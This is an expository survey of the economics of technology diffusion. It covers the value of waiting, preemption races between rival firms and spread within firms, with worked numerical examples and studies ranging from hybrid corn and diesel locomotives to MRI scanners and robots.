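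The two delays add up. If buyers would take 5.5 years with unlimited manufacturing capacity, and manufacturers would take 11 years with buyers already waiting, diffusion takes 16.5 years. Someone who fitted an epidemic model to the sales figures would attribute all 16.5 years to the buyers. Improvements that lower h raise the ceiling and shorten the 10–90 time. If the improvements continue, the curve becomes asymmetrical, with a long upper tail. Thirtle and Ruttan criticize the model for having only one typical firm and one innovation.

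Capacity can also depend on how many people have the necessary skills. Bessen and Nuvolari studied three nineteenth-century cases in which inventors shared improvements with their competitors, in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*. The new technology still coexisted with an inferior one for a decade or more, often because too few people knew how to build, install and run it. Prices stayed high enough for producers using the old technology to survive, so firms with the new technology made good profits even after telling their rivals how it worked. The sharing also led to a stream of small improvements.

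*The role of supply factors in the diffusion of new process technology* (Stoneman and Ireland, 2008, a reprint of an article from the 1980s) adds a monopoly supplier of a new machine to a probit model. The monopolist wants early profits, but its costs rise if it produces too much at once and fall as it gains experience. It does best by lowering the price gradually, which attracts buyers who gain progressively less from the machine. In this model diffusion doesn't require rising wages, but it follows an S-curve only if the supplier learns by doing. With several suppliers, the price is lower and more firms eventually adopt the machine, but it spreads no faster.

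Thirtle and Ruttan report that Stoneman and David found government publicity effective when suppliers compete, but that a monopolist's response could cancel its effect. Subsidies increased use under both competition and monopoly.

### Slow users or a poor product?

One explanation for much of the apparent slowness is simply that early versions of the product were inferior. This is convincing for jets and at least plausible for tractors, and it fits Sutch's evidence that hybrid corn was a doubtful purchase in the early 1930s. The strongest support is Gross's finding that farmers who could make good use of the early tractor bought it quickly. If lack of information or credit had been the main problem, it should have held them back too.

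Manuelli and Seshadri cite contrary evidence from Sally Clarke, who estimated that for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but had not. Her calculation uses the tractors and wages of the time, so later improvements cannot explain the gap. But it assumes that each farmer needed his own machine, and some of those without one may have hired a neighbour's, as farmers had done with the reaper.

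A technology's early inferiority is also harder to separate from slow adoption than the tractor model suggests. If a product improves only through use and buyers all wait for it to improve, as firms might in the model by Silverberg and colleagues, their waiting delays the improvement. An economist who took the resulting quality and prices as given would find that nobody had adopted too late.

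## When to adopt: the value of waiting and the pressure of rivals

Waiting for a better or cheaper machine can make sense even when the one on sale is worth buying. Suppose a machine costs $1,000, never wears out and saves a firm $120 a year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, $120 a year forever is worth $2,400, so the firm would gain $1,400 by buying today. But if the price is falling by 10 percent a year, the firm can gain more by waiting. In a year's delay it loses $120 in savings, but it earns $50 in interest on the unspent money and then pays about $100 less for the machine.

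Let b be the yearly benefit, C(t) the price at time t and r the interest rate. A firm that buys at time t gains [b/r − C(t)]e^−rt in today's money. Setting the derivative of this to zero gives the best date, which comes when

b = rC + yearly fall in C

The firm should therefore wait until the yearly benefit, b, equals the interest on the price plus the yearly fall in the price. If the price falls at a steady proportional rate λ, the firm should buy when the price C reaches b/(r + λ), where r is the interest rate.

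| Yearly fall in price | Buy when the price reaches | Wait from today |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,200 | none |
| 10% | $800 | 2.2 years |
| 20% | $480 | 3.7 years |
| 30% | $343 | 3.6 years |

A faster fall lowers the price worth waiting for, but the price also gets there sooner, so the wait eventually stops lengthening.

The rule delays the whole diffusion curve. In a probit model, a firm that ignores future prices adopts once b reaches rC, while one that looks ahead waits until b reaches (r + λ)C. Both thresholds fall at the rate λ, so if all firms look ahead, the curve has the same slope but comes ln[(r + λ)/r]/λ years later. The delay is 11 years when the interest rate is 5 percent and the price falls by 10 percent a year. Karshenas and Stoneman found that expected changes in the cost of machine tools affected their adoption, which suggests that firms look ahead.

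Rosenberg argued in 1976 that expected improvements delay purchases too. Suppose today's $1,000 machine saves $120 a year and next year's will save $150 for the same price. A firm that waits loses $120 in savings this year but gains an extra $30 every year afterwards, which is worth $600. The next improvement may then justify another wait. Firms can avoid these repeated delays if they can resell the machine or upgrade it cheaply.

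*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of theory and evidence, describes a model by Balcer and Lippman in which the mere announcement of a discovery can delay adoption of the technology already on sale. Weiss found some support for this among makers of printed circuit boards. Uncertainty about further progress discouraged them from adopting surface-mount technology, then a new production process.

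### Uncertain value and money that cannot be recovered

Waiting has a further advantage if the firm does not know what the machine will be worth and cannot resell it. Suppose a $1,000 machine will turn out to be worth either $1,600 or $600, with equal probability, and the firm will learn which in a year. Buying now brings an average gain of $100. A firm that waits buys only in the good case, so it gains $600 half the time, or $300 on average, before allowing for a year's interest and missed savings. If the maker promised to take the machine back at full price, the firm could buy now and still avoid the loss.

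The chance to buy later resembles a financial option, which gives its owner the right but not the obligation to buy something. In the standard model, which Hoppe traces to work by McDonald and Siegel and by Dixit and Pindyck, the value V of a project fluctuates, and a firm can obtain the project at any time by paying an irrecoverable cost I. The firm chooses a trigger value V* at which to invest. A higher trigger brings a larger gain, V* − I, but the firm has to wait longer for the project's value to reach it, and it may never do so.

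The number β measures how heavily this delay counts. A promise of $1, payable when the value first reaches V*, is worth (V/V*)^β dollars today. The firm therefore chooses V* to maximize

(V* − I)(V/V*)^β

and the solution is

V* = [β/(β − 1)] × I

The number β is itself the positive solution of

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0

Here r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility, measured as the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in the project's value. The payout rate, δ, is the yearly benefit of owning the project, as a share of its value. The firm gives up this benefit while it waits. With r and δ both at 4 percent and σ at 20 percent, the equation reduces to β² − β − 2 = 0, so β is 2 and the project must be worth twice its cost before the firm invests. The table shows why, for a project that costs $1,000 and is worth $1,000 today.

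| Trigger | Gain on investing | Today's value of $1 at the trigger | Today's value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | $200 | 69 cents | $139 |
| $1,500 | $500 | 44 cents | $222 |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | 25 cents | $250 |
| $2,500 | $1,500 | 16 cents | $240 |
| $3,000 | $2,000 | 11 cents | $222 |

The project would have to be worth only 1.4 times its cost at a volatility of 10 percent, but 3.7 times at 40 percent. A higher payout rate makes waiting more expensive. With volatility at 20 percent, raising the payout rate from 4 to 8 percent lowers the required multiple from 2 to 1.4.

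The wait can last forever. When the interest rate equals the payout rate, the project's value has no upward trend, so a project worth $1,000 today has only an even chance of ever reaching $2,000. Some firms that never adopt would have made money by buying at $1,500.

Farzin and colleagues applied this method to technologies that improve at unpredictable times. According to Hoppe, they found that a firm able to adopt only once should wait longer than a simple comparison of value and cost implies. Doraszelski showed that this remains true if the firm can switch several times. He also argued that waiting for improvements could explain long delays in adopting new steelmaking technology. The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance, dates from 1949, but no major American producer adopted it until 1964. The dates alone are weak evidence for his argument, because steel companies with working furnaces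 would also have delayed under Salter's rule for scrapping old equipment.

### Learning whether the innovation is good

In the option model the value itself changes. The economist Richard Jensen considered an innovation that is good or bad from the start, while the firm only gradually finds out which. His model, in *Adoption and diffusion of an innovation of uncertain profitability* (Jensen, 1982), gives the firm free information in the form of signals that are either favourable or unfavourable. A good innovation produces favourable signals with probability θ₁ and a bad one with a lower probability θ₀. If the firm starts with a belief g that the innovation is good, then after n signals, k of them favourable, the odds that it is bad are

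[(1 − g)/g] × (θ₀/θ₁)^k × [(1 − θ₀)/(1 − θ₁)]^(n − k)

Suppose θ₁ is 60 percent and θ₀ is 30 percent. Each favourable signal then halves the odds that the innovation is bad, and each unfavourable one multiplies them by 1.75. A firm that starts out 20 percent confident that the innovation is good needs four favourable signals in a row to become 80 percent confident.

Jensen proved that the best policy is to wait until confidence reaches a certain level and then adopt. If that level is 75 percent, the sceptical firm will need more than a dozen signals on average before it adopts a good innovation, because some will be unfavourable. A firm that starts out 50 percent confident will need about half as many. Two firms with the same machines, costs and information can therefore adopt years apart.

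Early adopters in this model are also more likely to be wrong. If an innovation is bad, the sceptical firm has at most a one in twelve chance of adopting it after a run of misleadingly good signals, while the more optimistic firm's chance could be up to one in three. The sceptical firm will eventually adopt any good innovation, because free signals keep arriving until it is convinced.

That changes if the firm has to pay for information. In *Information Acquisition and the Adoption of New Technology* (McCardle, 1985), the firm also has a lower limit, below which it stops investigating, so it may permanently reject a good innovation after a few discouraging results. Jensen later found that firms better at gathering information learn faster but also demand stronger evidence, which tends to make them adopt later. Consistent with this prediction, the circuit-board makers in Weiss's study who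 had more skill and knowledge were less inclined to adopt early, which an observer could easily mistake for inertia.

### Rivals who commit to a date

A firm that waits may lose business to a competitor that adopts sooner. *On the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) analyses two identical firms that learn of a cost-cutting innovation on the same day. The cost of introducing it falls over time. Each firm commits to an adoption date at the outset, as if it could not see its rival's move in time to respond.

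In an example with made-up figures, two firms each earn $10 million a year with the old technology. If one adopts the new technology, it earns $20 million a year and its rival earns $8 million. Once both have adopted, each earns $13 million. Adoption initially costs $200 million, and this cost falls by 10 percent a year. The interest rate is 5 percent.

The waiting rule applies to each firm separately. The first adopter, or leader, raises its profit by $10 million a year, so it should adopt when 15 percent of the cost equals $10 million. The cost falls to that level, $67 million, in year 11. The follower raises its annual profit by only $5 million, from $8 million to $13 million, so it should wait until the cost falls to $33 million, in year 18.

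Two identical firms therefore adopt seven years apart, although both know exactly what the innovation is worth. The gap arises because adoption is worth less to a firm whose rival already has the technology. If the follower gained as much as the leader, both would choose the same date. *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) extends the result to any number of firms, which still adopt one after another. So a spread of adoption dates does not prove that firms differ or that some are badly informed.

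### Rivals who can react

In the example, the leader gains $19.8 million in today's money compared with a world without the innovation, while the follower gains only $4.1 million. Neither firm has reason to accept the follower's role if it can change its plans. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models firms that immediately see what their rivals have done and can respond.

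To find the outcome, we work backwards from the follower's decision. Once one firm has adopted, the other does best by waiting until year 18, as before. Both firms know this, so they can calculate how much the leader and the follower would each gain for any date of first adoption. The table gives these gains in millions of dollars of today's money.

| First adoption | Leader's gain | Follower's gain |
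|---|---|---|
| Year 11 | 19.8 | 4.1 |
| Year 8 | 16.7 | 0.4 |
| Year 5 | 4.1 | −3.9 |
| Year 4 | −3.2 | −5.5 |
| Year 3.66 | −6.1 | −6.1 |
| Year 3 | −12.5 | −7.2 |

If one firm plans to adopt in year 11, the other would do better to adopt just before it. The first firm would then want to move earlier still, and the same reasoning applies whenever the leader would do better than the follower. This is true even in year 4, when the leader would be worse off than if nobody had invented the technology, because the follower would be even worse off. In year 3.66 leading and following are worth the same, and neither firm gains by moving sooner. One firm adopts then, at a cost of $139 million, and the other follows in year 18.

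Economists call this result rent equalization, rent being the profit from the innovation. The race eliminates the advantage of being first. Both firms make a loss in this example, which does not have to happen, but the race always makes the first adoption earlier than the leader would have chosen in Reinganum's game, while the date of the second stays the same. Preemption, or adopting early to get ahead of a rival, therefore stretches the lower end of the diffusion curve. In this example, it widens the gap between the two adoptions from seven years to fourteen.

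Both firms would prefer to adopt together in year 23, when each would gain $12.6 million. They cannot keep to this plan, because either could gain $19.8 million by breaking it in year 11. But if the only user of the technology earned $16 million a year instead of $20 million, a firm could gain at most $11.3 million by adopting first, so neither would want to break the plan. Each can wait safely because it knows that if it adopted early, the other would follow too soon for the lead to be worth much.

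Fudenberg and Tirole conclude that late joint adoption is possible when the gain from preemption is small enough. It is not certain, since two firms that each expect the other to move could still race. Fudenberg and Tirole also show that returns need not be equal when there are more than two firms.

The race depends on each firm being sure that its rival is ready to adopt. Hoppe reports that, in a model by Hendricks, doubts about the rival's ability to innovate delay the first adoption and let the leader keep some of its advantage. Regulation of prices or entry can also slow adoption by reducing the reward for getting ahead.

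### Evidence of preemption

Preemption is difficult to detect because a firm that adopts early to beat a rival looks much like one that adopts early because the technology is profitable. Karshenas and Stoneman studied machine tools and found little sign that a firm's place in the order of adoption mattered. Genesove studied American daily newspapers between 1964 and 1967, when some were adopting offset presses. Hoppe reports that in towns where one of two newspapers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt than it would otherwise have been. Preemption would explain this, since the survivor had no rival left to beat, but a town that had lost a newspaper may also have been a poor place to invest in a new press.

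*Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion*, by Shilong Sun and co-authors, offers a sharper test, using the spread of drive-in cinemas in the United States between 1945 and 1957. Owners could expect few cinemas to open in a small market, and in a large one rivals would come whatever the first owner did. Opening early could therefore keep a competitor out only in a mid-size market. The paper finds that the chance of an early opening did not simply rise with market size, as it would have if owners had cared only about the number of customers. According to the estimated model, mid-size markets had up to 50 percent more early entrants than they would have had without strategic motives, though the eventual number of cinemas was the same.

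Preemption mattered less when American hospitals bought magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners. In *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, Schmidt-Dengler (2006) used differences between hospitals in adoption dates, competition and demand to estimate the profits and costs in a timing game. He then calculated how the outcome would change without competition and divided the difference into business stealing and preemption. Business stealing is the profit that a hospital gains at its rivals' expense, which a common owner would not count as a gain. Preemption is the additional effect of trying to adopt before rivals.

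The same division is possible in the two-firm example. A common owner would equip only one firm, in year 13, because the two firms together would earn $28 million a year if one used the technology and $26 million if both did. The combined gain would be $55 million in today's money. Business stealing between firms committed to their adoption dates cuts this by $31 million, to $24 million. The race to be first has a similarly large effect, cutting it by another $36 million and leaving a loss of $12 million.

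In the hospital data, by contrast, Schmidt-Dengler found that competition changed adoption dates and profits substantially, but mostly through business stealing. Preemption accounted for a small but statistically significant share. He inferred the hospitals' motives by modeling adoption as a timing game, so his split between the two effects is only as reliable as that model. *The Welfare Consequences of Free Entry in Vertical Relationships* also points to business stealing in Japan. It uses simulations to argue that unrestricted entry led medical institutions to buy too many MRI scanners, and that taxing or regulating the purchases would have left society better off.

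### When competition slows adoption

Having competitors can also lead firms to delay adoption, most obviously when each hopes to learn from the other's mistakes. If buying the $1,000 machine is the only way to find out whether it is worth $1,600 or $600, a firm on its own gains nothing by waiting, so it buys at once for an average gain of $100. A second firm that can watch the result gains $300 on average, because it buys only if the machine proves to be worth $1,600.

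Each firm would now rather go second. In a steady equilibrium, each must be indifferent between buying and waiting. Waiting costs 5 percent interest on the $100 gain, or $5 a year, and brings an extra $200 if the other firm buys first. These balance when each firm has a 2.5 percent chance of buying in any year, so the first purchase takes twenty years on average. Hoppe describes a model of this kind by Mariotti in which there is some chance that no firm ever adopts.

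Hoppe combined this waiting game with Fudenberg and Tirole's race. The firms race to be first if the innovation is likely to succeed, but each waits for the other to adopt first if success is doubtful enough. A small drop in the chance of success can therefore make both firms better off by ending an expensive race. Volatile demand can have a similar effect. In *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, two firms adding capacity in a growing market invest together, at the date that is best for society, if demand is volatile enough.

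The firm that moves second may also have a better product. In a model by Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube, firms choose when to launch a product whose quality improves over time. They race to launch if the improvement is cheap, but wait if it requires enough spending on research. Golder and Tellis studied 50 product markets and found that almost half of pioneers failed and that later entrants were more successful on average. Earlier research had tended to leave out the failures, which made being first look safer than it was. Both studies concern firms launching products rather than buying machines, so they are more relevant to the risks of moving first than to how long adopters wait.

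Finally, competition can reduce a firm's gain from adopting. Jin, Lien and Tao (2025), in *Diffusing Innovations Under Market Competition*, studied hospitals around Taipei that could adopt drug-eluting stents, small tubes that hold an artery open and release medicine. Stronger competition lowered prices but weakened the hospitals' incentive to adopt the stents. In the United States, however, Karaca-Mandic, Town and Wilcock found that competition encouraged adoption of the same technology. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, competition was a key factor for physicians but only a small one for hospitals. Rivals can take patients from a hospital that does not adopt, but they can also reduce what an adopting hospital earns from each patient, so we cannot tell from the number of competitors alone whether adoption will be early or late.

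## Spread within a firm after first adoption

Models of adoption timing usually cover only the period until a firm buys its first machine. That purchase completes adoption for a hospital that needs only one MRI scanner, but a railroad with its first diesel locomotive may still own several hundred steam engines, and replacing them can take another decade. Economists have studied this later stage much less, and Stoneman (2018), in *The diffusion of innovations*, calls it the "poor relation" of diffusion research.

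### From adopters to total use

The two stages combine in a simple way:

total use = share of firms that have adopted × average intensity of use

If an industry's firms are all the same size and 60 percent of them use a method, each for 20 percent of its output, the method accounts for 12 percent of the industry's output. If the adopters are larger and make 90 percent of the industry's output, the method accounts for 18 percent. A survey that records only whether firms use a method, as many surveys about AI do, would give 60 percent in both cases.

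Average intensity among adopters can also mislead by itself, because new adopters usually start small. Suppose ten out of a hundred equal-sized firms use a method for half their output. A year later they use it for 55 percent, and ten more firms have started at 5 percent. Average intensity has fallen from 50 to 30 percent, although no firm has cut back and total use has risen from 5 to 6 percent of all output.

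Spanish savings banks had 169 cash machines in 1981 and 20,244 in 1998, according to *Intrafirm diffusion of new technologies* (Fuentelsaz, Gomez and Polo, 2003). The ratio rose from one machine for every 62 branches to slightly more than one per branch. By 1998 mergers had left only 50 savings banks, averaging about 400 machines each, so a count of adopting banks would have missed nearly all of the growth.

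Battisti and Stoneman (2003), in *Inter- and intra-firm effects in the diffusion of new process technology*, found the same kind of gap in British engineering. Many years after computer-controlled machine tools were introduced, most firms could have them while only a small part of the industry's output was made on them. They also projected the data backwards and found that spread within firms had lagged behind spread between firms throughout.

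An invented example shows how such a lag changes the sources of growth. Suppose firms adopt a method at an even pace over twenty years, and each firm, once it adopts, moves all its output to the method at an even pace over twenty years. The last two columns split each decade's growth between the two factors. Each entry is the change in one factor times the average of the other factor's values at the start and end of the decade.

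| Year | Firms using it | Average intensity | Total use | Growth from new adopters (points) | Growth from deeper use (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 20 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| 30 | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0 | 37.5 |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 12.5 |

Suppose firms of equal size adopt a technology at a steady rate over 20 years, and each firm takes 20 years after adopting to extend it steadily to all its output. The share of firms using the technology rises from 10 to 90 percent in 16 years, while the share of output made with it takes 22 years to rise by the same amount. Half of the eventual use comes after the last firm has adopted. Total use follows an S-curve, even though adoption across firms and use within each firm both rise in straight lines.

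### From steam to diesel

Mansfield (1965), in *Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry*, studied how quickly American railroads replaced steam locomotives with diesels once they had started. He picked thirty major railroads at random and counted the years each took to raise the diesel share of its locomotive fleet from 10 to 90 percent. The average was nine years, but the railroads varied widely.

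| Years from 10 to 90 percent diesels | Railroads |
|---|---|
| 3–4 | 6 |
| 5–7 | 3 |
| 8–10 | 11 |
| 11–13 | 7 |
| 14 or more | 3 |

To explain the differences, he adapted his model of imitation between firms. Suppose a railroad starts with N steam locomotives and one diesel can replace r of them. It then has N/r places to fill with diesels. Let z be the share of places already filled. Mansfield assumed that the railroad fills a larger fraction of the remaining places each year as z rises, because its own experience makes the investment less risky. If that fraction is φz, then

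dz/dt = φz(1 − z)

This is the logistic equation again, with places in one fleet instead of firms in an industry.

He expected φ to depend on four things: the return on a diesel, the railroad's size, its liquidity (current assets relative to current liabilities) and how long after the first railroad it had started. Together they accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in speed. Railroads converted faster if they expected a higher return, had started later, were more liquid or were smaller.

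Some of these results are more reliable than others. The estimated effect of waiting was six times its standard error, and the effect of liquidity was almost three times its standard error. The ratio was only 1.8 for profitability and 1.2 for size, so the data on these thirty railroads do not firmly establish either effect. The profitability figures were also rough, since Mansfield had asked the railroads to estimate the average payback period on diesels bought between 1946 and 1957.

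Liquidity appears to affect how fast an innovation spreads within a firm, but Mansfield found no consistent relation between a firm's liquidity and how soon it first adopted an innovation. This may be because most large companies can afford a few trial machines, whereas replacing a whole fleet takes a lot of cash.

Mansfield thought late starters converted faster because they had learned from other railroads, but they may also have had better diesels to choose from. Mansfield's list of major railroad innovations, taken from earlier work by K. Healy, has separate entries for the diesel switcher (for moving cars around a yard), the diesel passenger locomotive and the diesel freight locomotive. A railroad that started with switchers might have had to wait for a suitable freight diesel before it could convert much further.

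Mansfield's measure also counts locomotives rather than the work they do. Suppose a railroad starts with 300 steam locomotives and each diesel replaces three. After it buys 50 diesels, it has 150 steam locomotives left, so diesels make up a quarter of the fleet but can do half the work. When he measured the use of diesels in freight service instead, the railroads still differed considerably, though by less.

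Old equipment explains some of the delay. The age of a railroad's steam locomotives did not significantly affect how fast it changed its fleet, but it did affect how fast it shifted work to diesels. However, railroads kept buying new steam locomotives long after the diesel came into use, as Jovanovic and MacDonald (1993) point out in *Competitive Diffusion*. Salter's rule for keeping old machines cannot explain these purchases, because a railroad had to pay for a new locomotive whether it was steam or diesel. Jovanovic and MacDonald attribute the purchases to the cost of obtaining information about the better technology. Railroads may instead have made the earlier purchases because no diesel yet suited the job.

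### Larger firms start sooner but finish later

In Mansfield's data, larger firms were slower to finish switching to a new technology, though the effect was weak. Fuentelsaz and colleagues review later studies that found the same pattern for machine tools, paper-making presses, continuous steel casting and supermarket scanners. However, larger firms tend to be earlier to adopt a technology in the first place.

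Romeo, who studied machine tools in ten American industries, suggested that a small firm needs less money to reach a given level of use and may make decisions faster. Mansfield added that a small railroad finds it expensive to maintain two kinds of locomotive.

Large firms may appear to adopt early and convert slowly partly because they have more plants. Suppose a machine is profitable in 10 percent of plants, scattered at random among firms, and every firm uses it wherever it is profitable. Then 10 percent of single-plant firms adopt it, and all of those use it fully. Among firms with twenty plants, 88 percent have at least one suitable plant and so adopt it, but on average these adopters use it in only 11 percent of their plants. As the machine gets cheaper, a single-plant firm goes from no use to full use in one step, while a large firm adds plants over many years, even though the share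 of plants using the machine rises at the same rate in both groups.

The study of scanners by Levin and co-authors fits this explanation. Scanners spread faster through chains with large stores, where each scanner was used more, and more slowly through chains that were large companies. They also spread more slowly through chains in concentrated markets.

### Learning inside the firm

A firm may limit its use of a new technique because it is unsure how well the technique works. Stoneman, in *Intra-Firm Diffusion, Learning and Profitability*, models a firm that chooses a mix of old and new techniques by weighing the expected return against the risk, much as an investor chooses a mix of shares. In a simplified version, let x be the share of output made with the new technique, μ the expected gain per unit, σ² the variance of the firm's estimate and a its aversion to risk. The firm maximizes μx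 − ½aσ²x², which gives

x = μ / (aσ²)

If a firm's uncertainty, σ, halved while its expected gain stayed the same, the firm would go from 20 percent to 80 percent.

The shape of the curve depends on where the evidence comes from. The firm's use is proportional to 1/σ², which measures how much evidence it has. If evidence arrives at a constant rate from other firms, use rises in a straight line. If it comes only from the firm's own use, at a rate c for each unit of x, then

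dx/dt = (μc/a)x

and use grows by a constant percentage a year until it nears its limit. The growth rate is proportional to μ, so a more profitable technique spreads faster, as Mansfield had assumed. In Stoneman's full model, the firm also pays a cost each time it changes its mix, and the level at which it stops is a result of the model instead of being set at 100 percent.

Iowa farmers' first plantings of hybrid corn were small, which fits this model. Farmers who started later made larger first plantings, which suggests that they had also learned from their neighbours.

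### Falling returns on successive uses

A fully informed firm may also use a technique for only part of its work because the technique suits some of that work better than the rest. Battisti, Canepa and Stoneman assume in *E-Business Usage Across and Within Firms in the UK* that a firm extends its use until the gain from one more unit equals the cost.

Suppose a firm has ten jobs, each needing its own machine at a cost of $100 a year. A machine saves $190 a year on the most suitable job, $170 on the next, and $20 less on each one after that. The fifth machine saves $110 and the sixth $90, so the firm buys five. If the yearly cost fell to $60, the firm would buy seven.

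The firm would lose money by mechanizing the other five jobs, which would save only $50 each on average. An outsider might miss this because the five existing machines save $150 each on average.

If each use of the technology made the next one more valuable, a firm in this model would adopt it fully or not at all. Partial use is therefore some evidence that returns fall as use grows, unless the firm is still learning or has not had time to finish switching.

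### Changes that must come with the technology

The remaining jobs may also be unprofitable only because the firm has not changed anything else. In the same example, suppose that for $150 a year the firm could train its staff to save another $40 with each machine. A firm with one machine would gain only $40 from the training and would not pay for it, but a firm with five would gain $200. The training would also make two more machines worth buying, and together these changes would raise the firm's yearly profit from $250 to $340.

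A firm can remain a light user because it has too few machines to justify the training, and without that training it has little reason to buy more.

In *The intra-firm diffusion of complementary innovations*, Battisti and Iona apply this reasoning to management practices in British workplaces. They measured how intensively each workplace used a set of practices that work better together, and found that the workplace's size, ownership and market concentration were important influences.

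### Evidence on partial use

If learning from experience is the main reason for gradual spread, a firm's use should grow with time since its first adoption. Stoneman and Battisti (1997), in *Intrafirm Diffusion of New Technologies*, found that this time mattered, along with firm size and the other technologies in use, but they found little support for the predictions of the original model in the field. The effect of time need not come from learning, because machines may also get cheaper or better over the same period, and old ones wear out.

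Battisti and Stoneman (2005), in *The intra-firm diffusion of new process technologies*, tested more directly whether profitability or learning better explained how intensively British engineering and metalworking firms used computer-controlled machine tools. They found that intensity of use depended on firm size and on the use of complementary technologies and management techniques, and they found little evidence of epidemic learning. These results favour explanations based on returns, including the need for accompanying changes, but do not rule out learning early on, since the tools had been in use for many years.

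In the e-business study's survey of 8,173 British firms, 83.2 percent used the internet in some way in 2000, but only 25.6 percent had gone beyond a basic presence or looking up information to taking orders or trading with other businesses online. Battisti and colleagues estimated which characteristics went with starting to use the internet and which went with using it more deeply.

| Characteristic of the firm | Basic use rather than none | Trading online rather than basic use |
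|---|---|---|
| More employees | more likely | no clear effect |
| More graduates | more likely | no clear effect |
| Research and development | more likely | more likely |
| New management techniques | more likely | more likely |
| Major reorganization | more likely | more likely |
| Process new to the market | no clear effect | more likely |

Size and education helped firms start trading online, but the firms that went further were also changing how they worked, as we would expect if deeper use requires other changes. However, all the answers cover the same three years, so a firm may have reorganized because it had begun trading online, or an energetic manager may have brought about both changes. Stoneman reports similar evidence from 1,497 British enterprises in 2009, where sales grew faster in firms that combined new products and processes with new management and marketing methods, though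 the same doubt about cause applies.

Competition also appeared to reduce the return on deeper use. For a given amount of online trading in an industry, firms were less likely to trade online if more of their competitors used the internet for any purpose. But a single survey cannot show whether competitors caused this or whether the industry's firms had something else in common, a difficulty known as Manski's reflection problem.

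The evidence that accompanying changes matter is therefore stronger for machine tools and e-business than for diesels. Learning may explain more of the diesel case, because railroads that started late switched faster and railroads kept buying steam locomotives. Firms also don't always have time to reach full use of a technology before they start buying its successor. Stoneman and Battisti found hints that firms use older technologies less as newer ones arrive, so a firm's use of a machine may peak well below 100 percent.

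## Measured speeds: industrial processes, machine tools and robots

Published diffusion times range from four years to several decades, partly because researchers have counted different things. The table gives the count, place and period for each case. The figures for machine tools and robots come from Mansfield (1988), in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*. The last row comes from Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*

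| Technology | Place and period | Count | Span | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | Iowa, from 1936 | Share of corn acreage | 10–90% | 4 |
| Hybrid corn | Tennessee, from 1943 | Share of corn acreage | 10–90% of an 80% ceiling | 13 |
| Electric motors | US factories, 1899–1929 | Share of horsepower | 10–90% | 31 |
| Electric power | North Carolina cotton mills, 1905–1926 | Share of mills using any | 10–90% | 20 |
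| Diesel locomotives | 30 US railroads, 1925–1960 | Share of each railroad's locomotives | 10–90% | 9 on average |
| Mansfield's twelve innovations | Four US industries, before 1961 | Large firms using it | First use to half | 8 on average |
| Numerically controlled machine tools | US industries, from the 1950s | Potential users that had started | First use to half | 5 on average |
| Robots | Ten US industries, to 1985 | Major potential users that had started | First use to half | 12 on average |
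| Robots | Four Japanese industries, to 1985 | Major potential users that had started | First use to half | 8 on average |
| Clothes washers | US households, 20th century | Households with one | 25–75% | over 40 |
| Video cassette recorders | US households, late 20th century | Households with one | 25–75% | under 10 |
| 25 major technologies | 139 countries, past two centuries | Arrival in a country | Invention to arrival | 42 on average |

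Some of these spans can be converted into 10–90 times, because going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling on a logistic curve takes exactly twice as long as going from 25 to 75 percent. If every household eventually bought a washer and a video recorder, the 10–90 time would be more than 80 years for the washer and less than 20 years for the video recorder.

The time from first use to use by half the firms depends on the number of firms, because the first user is a larger share of a small industry. In an industry of twenty firms, the 12 years for American robots would correspond to a 10–90 time of about 18 years. In an industry of ten firms, it would be 24 years. The last row cannot be converted to a 10–90 time because it gives the delay before diffusion begins in a country.

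### Which firms respond first

Mansfield (1963), in *The Speed of Response of Firms to New Techniques*, asked why some firms in an industry start years before others. For his 167 firms and fourteen innovations, he assumed that

years of waiting = Q × S^a × H^b

where S is the firm's size, H is the profitability of the investment for that firm, and Q differs from one innovation to the next. If a were −0.4, for example, a firm ten times as large as another would wait 60 percent less time.

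The estimates of a were consistently negative and statistically significant, so larger firms started sooner. Mansfield could measure profitability for only five of the innovations, and it had a significant effect for two. He also tested each firm's growth, overall profits, profit trend and liquidity, and the age of its president, but none of these was significant. In his later survey, Mansfield reports that firms with younger and better-educated managers did adopt sooner, at least in the industries where researchers had collected the data.

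A large firm may adopt a new type of machine early because it replaces machines more often, so an early start does not show that it is more enterprising. A firm with 100 machines that each last twenty years replaces about five a year, while a firm with one such machine may have to wait twenty years for a chance to try the new type.

Large firms can also adopt late because, as Salter argued, working equipment is cheap to keep. Ray (1969), in *The Diffusion of New Technology*, reports that large steel companies had built most of the open-hearth furnaces installed after the war, and suggests that this is why many were slow to adopt the basic oxygen process. A US Steel spokesman said in 1964, "We waited until we needed to replace old capacity."

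### Ten processes in six countries

Ray's article was the first report of an unusually broad comparison. In 1967 Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research invited institutes in Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Sweden to study the same new processes in their own countries. The French institute later withdrew and an American one joined. Nabseth and Ray published the full study in *The Diffusion of New Industrial Processes* (1974).

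The ten processes included oxygen steelmaking, continuous casting of steel, float glass, shuttleless looms, tunnel kilns for bricks and numerically controlled machine tools. No country had the right conditions for all of them. Oxygen furnaces took 22 percent of their metal from scrap, compared with 63 percent for open hearths. Oxygen furnaces were therefore better suited to France, where scrap supplied 37 percent of the metal for steel, than to Italy, where it supplied 63 percent. A new Swedish-Danish glassworks chose an older process, probably because the local market for thick, high-quality glass was too small for the output of even one float line. British maltsters had adopted gibberellic acid, a plant hormone, but German maltsters could not legally use it because the health ministry had still not ruled on an application made years before.

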